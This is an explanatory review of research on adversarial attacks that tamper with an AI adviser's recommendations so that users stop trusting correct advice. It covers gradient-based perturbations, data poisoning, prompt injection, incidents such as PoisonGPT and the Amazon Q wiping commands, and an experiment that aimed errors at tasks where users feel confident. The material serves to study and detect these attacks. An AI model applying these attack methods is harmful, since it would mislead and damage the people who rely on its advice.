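# Adversarial attacks that make people distrust an AI adviser, and how to detect them

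## What an attack on trust in an AI adviser is

In an attack on trust in an AI adviser, someone tampers with the system's recommendations so that the people who use it stop believing it. The users then keep rejecting its advice when the tampering has stopped and the advice is correct.

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person has a task, such as naming the bird in a photograph or deciding whether to approve a loan. An AI system, called the AI adviser, processes the same material and recommends an answer, but the person makes the final decision. Organisations keep a person in charge partly so that someone can overrule bad recommendations from a faulty or hacked model. An attack on trust exploits this safeguard by trying to make the person distrust the adviser and overrule good recommendations.

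Security researchers have mostly studied AI systems and neglected the people who use them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors, four of them with trust. They narrowed the list by keyword and text similarity before checking by hand, so they may have missed some, but the neglect is still clear.

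### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on an adviser and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, what a person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by counting. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), which reports the one human experiment on attacks of this kind, uses two measures. The reliance fraction is the share of tasks on which the person's final answer matches the adviser's. The switch fraction is the same share, taken only over tasks on which the person's first answer differed from the adviser's. It therefore excludes tasks where, for example, the person had already settled on "sparrow" and the adviser agreed, which count towards the reliance fraction even though the advice changed nothing.

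Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but either can occur without the other. A surgeon may believe that a model has a perfect record and still operate on her own judgement. Fan and colleagues describe this pattern for extremely risky work such as surgery and air-traffic control, but they also cite studies in which higher stakes made people more willing to use AI, so the effect of risk is not settled. A nurse sorting emergency patients may think little of the software and follow it anyway because there is no time to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons other than trust for relying on a system, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

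An attack could lower users' scores on a trust questionnaire without changing any of their decisions, so a lower score is not in itself a harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats the link between trust and decisions as a hypothesis to test, predicting that users who start an interaction with low trust will more often disregard correct recommendations and that users with high trust will more often accept wrong ones.

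Whether reliance is good depends on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the usual terms. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance is telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. A person who accepts everything from an adviser that is right 96% of the time will do well on average, but she does not show appropriate reliance in this sense because she doesn't tell good advice from bad.

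### How an attacker can change the advice

The best-studied method is the adversarial perturbation, a small deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output. An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and it turns this list into a score for every possible label. Calculus gives the rate at which any score changes as any pixel changes, such as how much the score for "gull" would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. The full list of these rates is called the gradient. Engineers use gradients to adjust the model during training, but an attacker leaves the model unchanged and uses them to adjust the picture.

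Projected gradient descent, the method in the 2023 experiment, does this in small steps:

1. Pick the wrong label that the model should give, and a limit ε on how far any pixel may move from its original value.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every pixel a small distance α in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely.
3. Pull any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the limit. This is the "projection".
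4. Repeat until the model gives the wrong label or the attacker runs out of steps.

In symbols, each round replaces the image x with Π(x − α · sign(∇L)). L is the model's loss, which is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen label, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. α is the step size, and Π is the projection that keeps the total change to each pixel value within the limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, no value changes by more than about 3% of the range, which a viewer will hardly notice. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and the small changes all push the model toward the chosen label.

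A change this hard to see helps an attack on trust because it hides the tampering and makes the adviser look incompetent. The user sees an ordinary, clear photograph of a sparrow with the recommendation "gull" beside it, and naturally concludes that the system cannot recognise a sparrow.

An attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradient, and security researchers call an attack with this access "white-box". *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines such access as complete knowledge of a model's architecture, parameters and set of labels. An attacker with less access can query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or can build a stand-in model, attack that, and hope that the same perturbation fools the real one. MITRE rates attacks by repeated query as generally less effective, and notes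 that the victim may be monitoring the queries. Some attackers need no digital access. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks* cites a case in which one strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign made a car's vision system misread it.

Attackers can also use methods other than perturbing an input. They can add false examples to the training data or change its labels, so that the model learns the errors. If the adviser is a language model, they can hide instructions in a document that it processes (prompt injection). They can also tamper with the software that carries the model's output to the screen. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) gives the example of an AI financial assistant whose explanations pass through such software, where an intruder can rewrite the text without changing the model's calculations.

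These routes differ in how precisely the attacker can target errors. Someone who controls the display software can alter one recommendation for one user at a chosen time. Poisoned training data tends to cause errors whenever a certain type of case comes up, unless the attacker has also planted a trigger that activates them. Precision is useful to the attacker because the 2023 experiment found some evidence that the choice of task affects how much reliance falls.

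### The trust-lowering attack and its opposite

A trust-lowering attack is tampering meant to make people reject the adviser's later, correct advice. The attacker could be anyone who gains when people stop listening, such as a competitor, a hostile state or a fraudster whom the adviser would otherwise catch. The attacker needs access to at least one of the entry points above. The version in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks* assumes much more, including white-box access and a view of whether the user accepts or rejects each recommendation. Each act of tampering takes work and risks exposure, so the attacker would like to tamper rarely. The immediate victim is the person who decides, although the patient or the borrower may suffer from the mistake.

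The word "later" matters in the definition because a user who rejects the tampered answer itself is showing good judgement. The damage begins when the tampered answer also makes her suspicious of later answers that nobody has altered.

Most attacks on AI advice instead depend on people's trust. A trust-preserving attack is tampering meant to make people accept wrong advice, and it fails once they stop trusting the adviser. *When AI Persuades* studied a case in which the attacker leaves the model and its answers unchanged and only adds persuasive explanations to wrong answers. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in these explanations as in honest ones accompanying correct answers. In their earlier paper, Fan and colleagues describe a self-limiting loop in which visible errors lower trust, and the attacker can no longer mislead users who have stopped relying on the model.

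| | Trust-lowering attack | Trust-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Users reject correct advice later | Users accept wrong advice now |
| The tampered answer | Works best if users see that it is wrong | Must pass as correct |
| Resulting error | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| When users lose trust | The attack has succeeded | The attack is over |

### What lost reliance costs

A small calculation shows the size of the harm. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time and the adviser is right 96% of the time. The second figure is the test accuracy of the bird-classifying model in the 2023 experiment, and the first is invented for illustration. Over ten tasks, a person who always follows the adviser can expect 9.6 correct answers. Now suppose that an earlier attack has left her following it on only 70% of tasks, again an invented figure, and using her own answer on the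 rest. She can expect

10 × (0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 8.52

correct answers. The attacker has cost her about one right answer in ten without touching any of the ten tasks. Over a thousand decisions the gap comes to 108 mistakes.

In general, the loss is the number of tasks, times the share on which she ignores the adviser, times the gap between its accuracy and hers. This assumes that she ignores it at random, which real people probably don't do. If she ignores it mainly where she knows the answer, and is right on 90% of those tasks, the loss over ten tasks falls from 1.08 to 0.18. If she ignores it mainly where she is weak, and is right on only 40% of those tasks, the loss rises to 1.68. Ignoring an adviser no more accurate than its user loses nothing, so the attack does the most harm when the adviser is much better than the people it advises.

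With these same numbers, the reliance fraction overstates how often she listens to the adviser. On the tasks where she ignores it, her own answer will still match the adviser's about 58% of the time, because both are often right. Her reliance fraction would therefore be about 87%, although she listens on only 70% of tasks.

### Awkward cases

Suppose a software update makes a radiology tool misread every image from one brand of scanner. The radiologists notice and ignore the tool from then on, even after the vendor fixes it. This could do as much harm as an attack meant to lower trust, but it is an accident because nobody intended the harm. Someone who sees only the errors and the fall in reliance cannot tell whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

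A rival company may want users to trust the tool less and profit if they do, but publishing accurate reports of the tool's mistakes is not an attack, because the rival has not tampered with anything. Users who hear of the mistakes may end up relying on the tool about as much as it deserves, and the definition should not let vendors call every hostile review an attack. The case would be different if the rival had caused the mistakes before publicising them. Invented reports share the attacker's aim, but they don't alter the tool's advice, and "disinformation" already describes them well enough.

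Floods of false alarms are harder to classify because the category depends on the attacker's intent, which analysts usually cannot observe. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who feed a detection system junk data that sets off more and more alerts, so that analysts waste time on them. The same junk data is a nuisance attack if the attacker only wants to waste that time, and a trust-lowering attack if the attacker wants tired analysts to dismiss the genuine alert that comes next.

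A similar loss of trust is happening in aviation, though not with an AI adviser. Counterfeit GPS signals can make an aircraft's ground-proximity warning system report nonexistent terrain, sometimes hours after the aircraft has left the affected area. OpsGroup, an association of people who work in flight operations, reported that these false alerts had become routine, that crews were losing trust in the system and that many were switching it off. A workgroup whose findings are hosted by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, ranked the degraded warning system as its greatest safety concern. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), the vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association warned that pilots who get used to discounting fake warnings may dismiss a real one. The loss of trust seems to be a by-product of the counterfeit signals rather than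 their purpose, so the case falls outside the definition. It still shows professionals abandoning a normally reliable safety system because outsiders had corrupted its inputs.

### The public record

A related entry in MITRE's catalogue, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, describes adversaries who degrade a model's performance with adversarial inputs to wear down confidence in it over time. The victim organisation then spends money on repairs and does by hand the work the model was supposed to do. The entry does not discuss how an individual user decides whether to accept a recommendation. Another entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, names reduced trust as one purpose of corrupting a dataset.

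The catalogue marks the model entry as "Realized", its label for techniques that have appeared in real incidents, but the linked cases are a poor fit. A third-party copy of the entry, PromptRiskDB's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, lists five cases, three of them research exercises. One of the two incidents is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users of the forum 4chan taught to produce racist abuse in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Tay gave no advice, and MITRE describes the aim as defacing it. In the other incident, a configuration error exposed the private code repository of the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which could have let an intruder corrupt the model. PoisonGPT is the closest fit among the exercises. Researchers at the company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one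 letter away from the original's. The two models differed by 0.1% on a standard benchmark. MITRE adds that users might lose trust in the application, or in AI generally, but this is conjecture, and nobody measured the effect.

In a more recent incident, in July 2025, a hacker slipped instructions to wipe users' files into Amazon's coding assistant Q. Amazon shipped them in a public release, but a syntax error kept the code from running. The hacker at least wanted to embarrass Amazon. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker said the aim was to expose the company's "security theater", and Fortune (2025) judged that the stunt had succeeded in this. The target was Amazon's reputation for security, and there is no sign that the hacker planned to make programmers reject good suggestions from Q.

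There seems to be no documented case of anyone tampering with an AI adviser to make its users reject correct advice. Victims might well mistake such an attack for ordinary error, which would keep it out of the record. People who gain the access needed for one may also usually find more profitable uses for it.

The closest precedent in purpose is Stuxnet, a computer worm that predates modern AI advisers and sabotaged uranium centrifuges at the Iranian plant of Natanz. It could have destroyed the centrifuges outright, but its makers held back. Hagerott (2014) argued in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* that the worm's primary target was the plant's staff, and that its makers wanted to confuse them and erode their technical confidence. An open attack would have delayed Iran by only a few months, because it had thousands of spare centrifuges. Ralph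 Langner, who analysed the worm, also thought that the Iranians would have blamed many of its effects on operator error. Both men were inferring intent from the outside, and the confidence at stake was the engineers' confidence in themselves and their plant, not in an adviser.

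## Which mistakes make people rely less on AI advice

For an attack on trust to work, a wrong recommendation has to change what the user does with the next one. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. The user notices that the recommendation was wrong.
2. She blames the adviser, and not herself, the question or bad luck.
3. She expects more mistakes, and so rejects advice she would otherwise have taken.

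All three have to hold. A user who misses the error acts on bad advice, and one who blames it on a blurry photograph has no reason to doubt the adviser next time. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without an attacker, in which the system made its own errors or the researchers scripted them. The findings should still largely apply to attacks, because a user who can't see the tampering should react to a tampered answer much as she would to an ordinary mistake.

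### Noticing the error

People can miss an error even after looking at the evidence that reveals it. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had learned to diagnose the same faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students followed it, including five who had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

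A user who cannot check an answer herself depends on outcome feedback, which is being shown the correct answer after she has decided. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this feedback makes. In the first three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, which were hard enough that people got only about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the answer they assigned.

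The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the correct answer all four times with some students and for the wrong answer all four times with others. In Experiments 1 and 2, a third group got two correct and two wrong answers. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always opposed the student's first answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched to the adviser's answer.

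In Experiment 1 (123 students), the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation, and in Experiment 2 (128 students) it never did. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. Experiment 3 (420 students) randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question. Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer.

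| Share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Adviser right 4 times | Right twice | Wrong 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint only, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
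| Experiment 3: hint only, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

The adviser's record greatly affected how persuasive it was when students got feedback, but made no detectable difference when they didn't. Without feedback, the adviser was about as persuasive after four wrong answers in a row as after four right ones. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 runs in the opposite direction, but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Even with feedback, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of the students who were unsure of their own answer to switch. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

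These figures need care when applied to an attack. In Experiment 3 the last piece of advice was always false, so the students who rejected it were showing good judgement, and the adviser's bad record protected them. Experiment 1 is closer to an attack because the adviser's last answer was correct for about half of the students. An adviser that had always been wrong until then shifted students' confidence less than one that had always been right, and the gap was about 28 percentage points larger when the last answer was true than when it was false (p = 0.04). Jones and colleagues had predicted the opposite. If the result holds up, a record of errors reduces the influence of correct answers more than that of false ones, which is what an attacker would want. But the result comes from 76 students, and the share who switched sides didn't show the same pattern.

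Feedback can also make people rely more on a good adviser. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples from real speed-dating events would go on a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing the estimate of a model that was right about 79% of the time. People who learned the true outcome after each prediction moved further towards the model's estimates than people who did not, although they also moved away from them more often (in 6.57% of cases, compared with 3.17%). Feedback therefore exposes an attacker's tampered answers, but it also gives people a reason to trust the adviser each time a later, untampered answer turns out to be correct.

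### Judging the adviser by agreement

People without feedback can still judge an adviser by comparing its advice with their own answers. The agreement heuristic is the habit of treating an adviser as accurate when it agrees with answers one is sure of. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this heuristic on 301 people, also with speed-dating predictions, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They first ran a pilot study to find 20 high-confidence tasks, on which people felt sure of their answers and at least 80% gave the same one. The majority answer was right on 14 of these tasks and wrong on six.

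Participants did the 20 tasks with one of three versions of a model, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the tasks. Lu and Yin chose the model's answers so that all three versions were right exactly 70% of the time. Participants then made ten more predictions, on tasks about which people tend to be unsure, and all three versions gave identical advice on these. Participants never saw the correct answers.

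Participants who had seen more agreement relied more on the model in the last ten tasks, whether its advice there was right or wrong. Between the lowest and highest levels of agreement, the agreement fraction (Lu and Yin's term for how often people's final answers matched the model's) differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and the switch fraction differed by about half a standard deviation. The low-agreement version's performance did not justify the lower reliance. It disagreed with the majority on 12 tasks, and on six of them the model was right and the majority wrong.

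In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin displayed the model's overall accuracy (50% or 80%) before the last ten tasks. People then based their reliance on that figure, and their agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect. In a third experiment, disagreeing with the model on tasks where people felt confident reduced their reliance only if they had agreed with it mainly on other tasks where they felt confident.

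So these participants adjusted their reliance without feedback, while the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not. The design of the later experiments probably explains the difference. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. The always-right adviser agreed with her on the first pair and disagreed on the second, and the always-wrong adviser did the reverse, so each agreed with her twice. A student who judged by agreement would have rated the two advisers equally, and Jones and colleagues suggest that holding agreement constant may have prevented students from learning this way.

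An attacker could exploit the agreement heuristic even when users never find out who was right. The tampered answers would have to contradict the user on questions where she feels confident, but they could still be correct.

### Blaming the adviser

A user can reject a particular answer without thinking any worse of its source. In Experiment 2, the one without feedback, the always-wrong adviser won over 53% of students in those early conversations where it disagreed with them, against 83% for the always-right adviser. Students therefore resisted a good many of the falsehoods. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Yet on the fifth question they gave in to both advisers at the same rate. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to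 conclude that the adviser was unreliable. (Whether people suspect an honest mistake or a deliberate lie is a separate question.)

People also seem to lose more trust when an error does harm. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 university students matched rotated shapes, saw an imperfect automated aid's answer, and then gave a final answer. Their trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong first answer, and second most when it contradicted a right one. In both cases, trust fell further if the student's final answer was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues similarly found that when people had followed the model's advice and it turned out worse than their own first estimate, their trust dropped on the tasks that followed, and they often moved against the advice.

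This makes it hard for an attacker to choose which errors to cause. A crude error, such as "gull" beside a clear photograph of a sparrow, is easy to notice, but the user will overrule it, get the answer right and lose nothing, so she may not hold it against the adviser for long. A subtle error that she follows will annoy her much more if she discovers it, but she won't discover it without feedback. The shape-matching result also shows a limit of the agreement heuristic. Agreement makes an adviser look good only until the user learns that both of them were wrong, and then it seems to make the adviser look worse.

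The attacker does have one advantage here: if the perturbation is too small to see, the user can't blame the picture.

### Expecting more errors

The classic evidence that people turn away from a machine after seeing it err comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title refers to the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In the paper's motivating example, a driver shrugs off a slow route to work if she chose it herself, but becomes reluctant to use her GPS again if the GPS chose it.

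In the first of five studies, 361 people took the role of admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

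In all four studies that compared the two groups, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Yet human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had never watched it, although in the smaller of the two airline studies that difference could have been due to chance.

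Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how well they expected the model to perform. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 American states exactly right, while those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15. It actually ranked six correctly. Seeing the errors had made people's expectations more realistic, but they then made the mistake of turning to a forecaster who was even less accurate.

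Part of the reason may be that participants thought a machine would keep making the same mistakes. In the research by Dietvorst and colleagues, they rated a human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Watching the model reduced confidence in it in all four studies, while watching the human reduced confidence in the human in only one.

Jones and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a fourth experiment, in which 263 people took advice from either the language model GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback after each conversation. The model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right only twice. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers offer two explanations. People may think a language model is more consistent than a person, so that its past errors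 predict its future ones. Or the human advisers may have explained even correct answers so badly that a good record did not make them more persuasive. The model's rate also had more room to drop, since in the first conversation it persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with, compared with 50% for the humans. Across the experiments, reliance on the language model mostly started high and fell when feedback revealed errors.

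The findings above all involve advisers that made many errors. Participants in the admissions studies watched 15 forecasts that were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and an adviser that is wrong in half of its conversations is also unreliable. To tamper only rarely, an attacker needs to know how a single mistake affects trust, and the spacecraft experiment gives some idea. One group of students saw the aid get its first diagnosis wrong and the next 20 right. Their trust dropped sharply and was still low after the first five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but did not reach the level of a group that had seen no failure.

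These students trusted the aid less and checked it more, opening 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, against 92.0% in the other group. Across the whole experiment, 4.5% of the students who had already seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Letting the aid fail once had in effect made Reichenbach and colleagues' students better users, which is less encouraging for an attacker. Expecting more errors leads to under-reliance only when users respond by ignoring advice instead of checking it, which they are presumably more likely to do where checking is slow, expensive or impossible.

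### Errors on easy tasks

The easy-task hypothesis is that people rely less on an adviser after it fails at a task they themselves find easy than after it fails at one they find hard. This is plausible because someone who sees an adviser fail to recognise a sparrow would probably doubt that it can recognise a rare warbler.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported the original evidence in 2006, from experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, which lowered their overall performance. Misses and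 false alarms had similar effects. A trust-lowering attack aims for a very similar outcome, in which users reject the aid's advice more often where they most need help.

Twenty years later, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same result with a generative AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, they recruited 577 American adults to judge a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. Each participant first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed before each attempt whether it would succeed, then saw the result. At the end they read a summary that included the percentage of errors.

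Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth, so the bid measures how willing they are to rely on it.

The mean bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams hardly mattered. People bid $0.23 on average after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing them on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.16). The gap was no larger after several errors than after one.

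A tool that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 0.50 × *p* dollars per attempt to someone who cares only about average winnings. Based on the failures they had watched, participants should have valued the tool at roughly $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but their bids fell by only six. They bid far too little after seeing one error and about the right amount after seeing five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's, which the calculation ignores. Still, the calculation suggests that they responded fairly weakly to errors.

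The finding that errors on easy tasks have no effect is also uncertain. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, but the entire effect of going from one error to five was six cents, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a cent or two. On a questionnaire about how useful people expect AI to be, errors on easy tasks lowered scores more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed on tasks labelled easy. Errors on easy tasks thus seem to hurt people's opinion of a system fairly reliably, but it is less certain that they change how people use it.

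### A possible reconciliation

Errors on easy tasks may have reduced reliance in 2006 because people could see them. People who aren't shown the correct answers can catch a mistake only when they already know the answer, which happens mostly on easy tasks. On a hard task they miss the same mistake, so it doesn't reduce their reliance on the adviser. This explanation is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested it directly.

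This explanation would account for the result of Anthis and colleagues, who revealed whether each diagram had succeeded and then stated the error rate. Failures were as visible on complex diagrams as on simple ones, so simplicity no longer helped people notice them. Similarly, when Lu and Yin displayed the model's accuracy, agreement stopped mattering. The explanation also fits the students who argued with GPT-4.5 without feedback. They felt sure of their answers in the first four conversations but were wrong in half of them, so their confidence could not help them tell a good adviser from a bad one.

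People are usually both confident and correct when they identify a common bird in a clear photograph. If an attacker makes the adviser fail on such pictures, it becomes less accurate and visibly disagrees with its users more often. Neither of the experiments without feedback reproduced this combination, because Jones and colleagues varied accuracy while holding agreement constant, and Lu and Yin did the reverse. Four wrong answers did not damage the adviser in Experiment 2, but this is therefore only weak evidence that an attack on easy pictures would also fail.

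Some evidence suggests that visibility does not fully explain why errors reduce trust. On the questionnaire, easy errors lowered people's opinion of AI further even when the researchers had revealed every failure. The students in Experiment 2 also seem to have recognized many of the falsehoods, yet they relied on the adviser as much as before. Seeing an error may be necessary for losing trust, but it is clearly not always enough.

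The 2006 and 2026 results may also differ for other reasons. People have had years to get used to AI systems that do hard things well and easy things badly, so a silly mistake may no longer surprise them. Anthis and colleagues found a hint of this in an exploratory analysis of one subgroup, which needs repeating. Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The study's tasks also covered a narrow range of difficulty, from three boxes in a diagram to seven, and participants could not earn the reward without the tool. In the target-search task, people could search for themselves, so they had good reason to stop relying on an aid that failed at what they could do themselves.

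An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether the adviser makes errors on easy or hard tasks, showing the correct answers to only half of the participants, and letting everyone use their own judgement instead of the advice. If easy errors reduce reliance more than hard ones because people can notice them, the difference should appear only among participants who never learn the answers. If they do so because they make the adviser look stupid, the difference should appear in both groups. Under the first explanation, an attacker could tamper with almost any task when users soon learn the truth, as they do with a weather forecast, but would otherwise have to target tasks that users already know how to do.

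## The experiment on the timing of attacks

Research on trust-lowering attacks starts with *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, a 2023 paper by Zhuoran Lu, Zhuoyan Li, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin at Purdue University. They tested whether an attacker does more damage by tampering with tasks on which users feel confident. Lu and Yin had already found that people judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them on such tasks. This suggested that errors on those tasks would reduce trust in the adviser more than errors scattered at random.

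The paper calls this choice the "timing" of the attack, which is a little misleading because the experiment varied which tasks the attacker tampered with and did not compare early attacks with late ones.

### Finding the high-confidence tasks

The task was to name the bird in a photograph, choosing from nine categories such as sparrow and gull. The researchers took about 60 photographs of each category from a public collection. They used most of them to train the adviser, an image classifier built on a standard network called ResNet, and a fifth, or a little over 100, to test it. The adviser named 96% of the test photographs correctly.

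An attacker who wants to hit high-confidence tasks has to pick them out before the user answers. To find them, the researchers ran a pilot study in which 179 people each named 20 birds without any help. They then scored every photograph by how far people agreed about it:

sᵢ = (number of people who gave the most common answer to photograph i) ÷ (number of people who answered it)

If seven people see a photograph and five of them answer "sparrow", its score is 5/7, or 0.71. Consensus serves as a sign of confidence here, on the assumption that people agree about birds they find easy and feel sure of those answers. The score is rough because the pilot produced about 3,600 answers for some 540 photographs, or six or seven each, so one changed answer could move a score by about 15 percentage points.

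The researchers then split the photographs at the median score into high-confidence and low-confidence groups, and trained a second network to predict a photograph's group from the image alone. The network was right 87% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An attacker can use a predictor like this to estimate how sure people will be about a photograph that nobody in the pilot has seen.

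### Four versions of the attack

The experiment had four groups, one for each combination of two choices by the attacker. The attacker tampered either with random tasks or with tasks that the predictor rated as high-confidence. On those tasks, the attacker made the model give either a random wrong label or the "least likely" one.

The researchers found the least likely label using the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents images internally. They averaged the embeddings of all the training photographs of each kind of bird, compared the embedding of the photograph under attack with the nine averages, and chose the kind it resembled least. They reasoned that an adviser looks more foolish if it mistakes a sparrow for a very different bird. In every group, the attacker had full access to the model and used projected gradient descent to produce the errors.

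### A participant's 26 tasks

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The base payment was $1.20. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, which left 225 people.

Participants began with a tutorial that showed examples of the nine birds. For each photograph, they then gave their own answer, saw the model's, and gave a final answer, either keeping or changing their first. They each did this 26 times, in two phases.

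Phase 1 had 16 photographs, half of them high-confidence and half low-confidence according to the pilot, and the attacker tampered with five. Participants then rated the model's competence, reliability and understandability, and their faith in it, on seven-point scales. Phase 2 had ten more photographs, the same for everybody, and the attacker tampered with none of them. The model was right about all ten, so any participant who chose a different answer was wrong. At the end, participants reported how much they trusted the model.

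For Phase 2, the researchers chose photographs on which 33% to 67% of the pilot participants had agreed. They expected trust to matter most for these photographs, because people who have some idea of the answer but aren't certain have the most reason to weigh the advice. This choice makes an effect easier to detect, but the effect would probably be smaller across an ordinary mix of easy and hard photographs.

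Participants in every group completed all three steps of each task without outcome feedback. If errors on easy tasks matter because people can see them, they should matter most when there is no feedback. But without a group that received feedback for comparison, the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the idea that easy errors make an adviser look stupid.

The two ways of choosing tasks were also more similar than they may seem, because half of the Phase 1 photographs were high-confidence. A random choice of five includes two or three of these on average, and includes none only about once in 78 draws. The experiment therefore compared roughly five errors on high-confidence tasks with roughly two and a half. Every group had five planted errors in total, so any difference between groups had to come from where the errors fell.

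### What the researchers found

People relied less on the model in Phase 2 if the attacker had targeted high-confidence tasks in Phase 1.

| Outcome | High-confidence attacks compared with random ones | p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance fraction | Lower | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Trust | Lower, but short of significance | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| Switch fraction | No significant difference | – | – |

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation between participants that is associated with the factor under study. Here, the choice of tasks accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance, and other differences between people accounted for nearly all the rest. If the groups were about equal in size, this corresponds to a gap of 0.29 standard deviations between the groups. Assuming that participants' reliance fractions had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap would be about six points,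 or a little over half a task out of ten.

The model was always right in Phase 2, so a participant's reliance fraction, the share of final answers that matched the model's, equals their accuracy. People who had seen the adviser fail on high-confidence tasks later misidentified slightly more birds, which is the kind of harm a trust-lowering attack is meant to cause.

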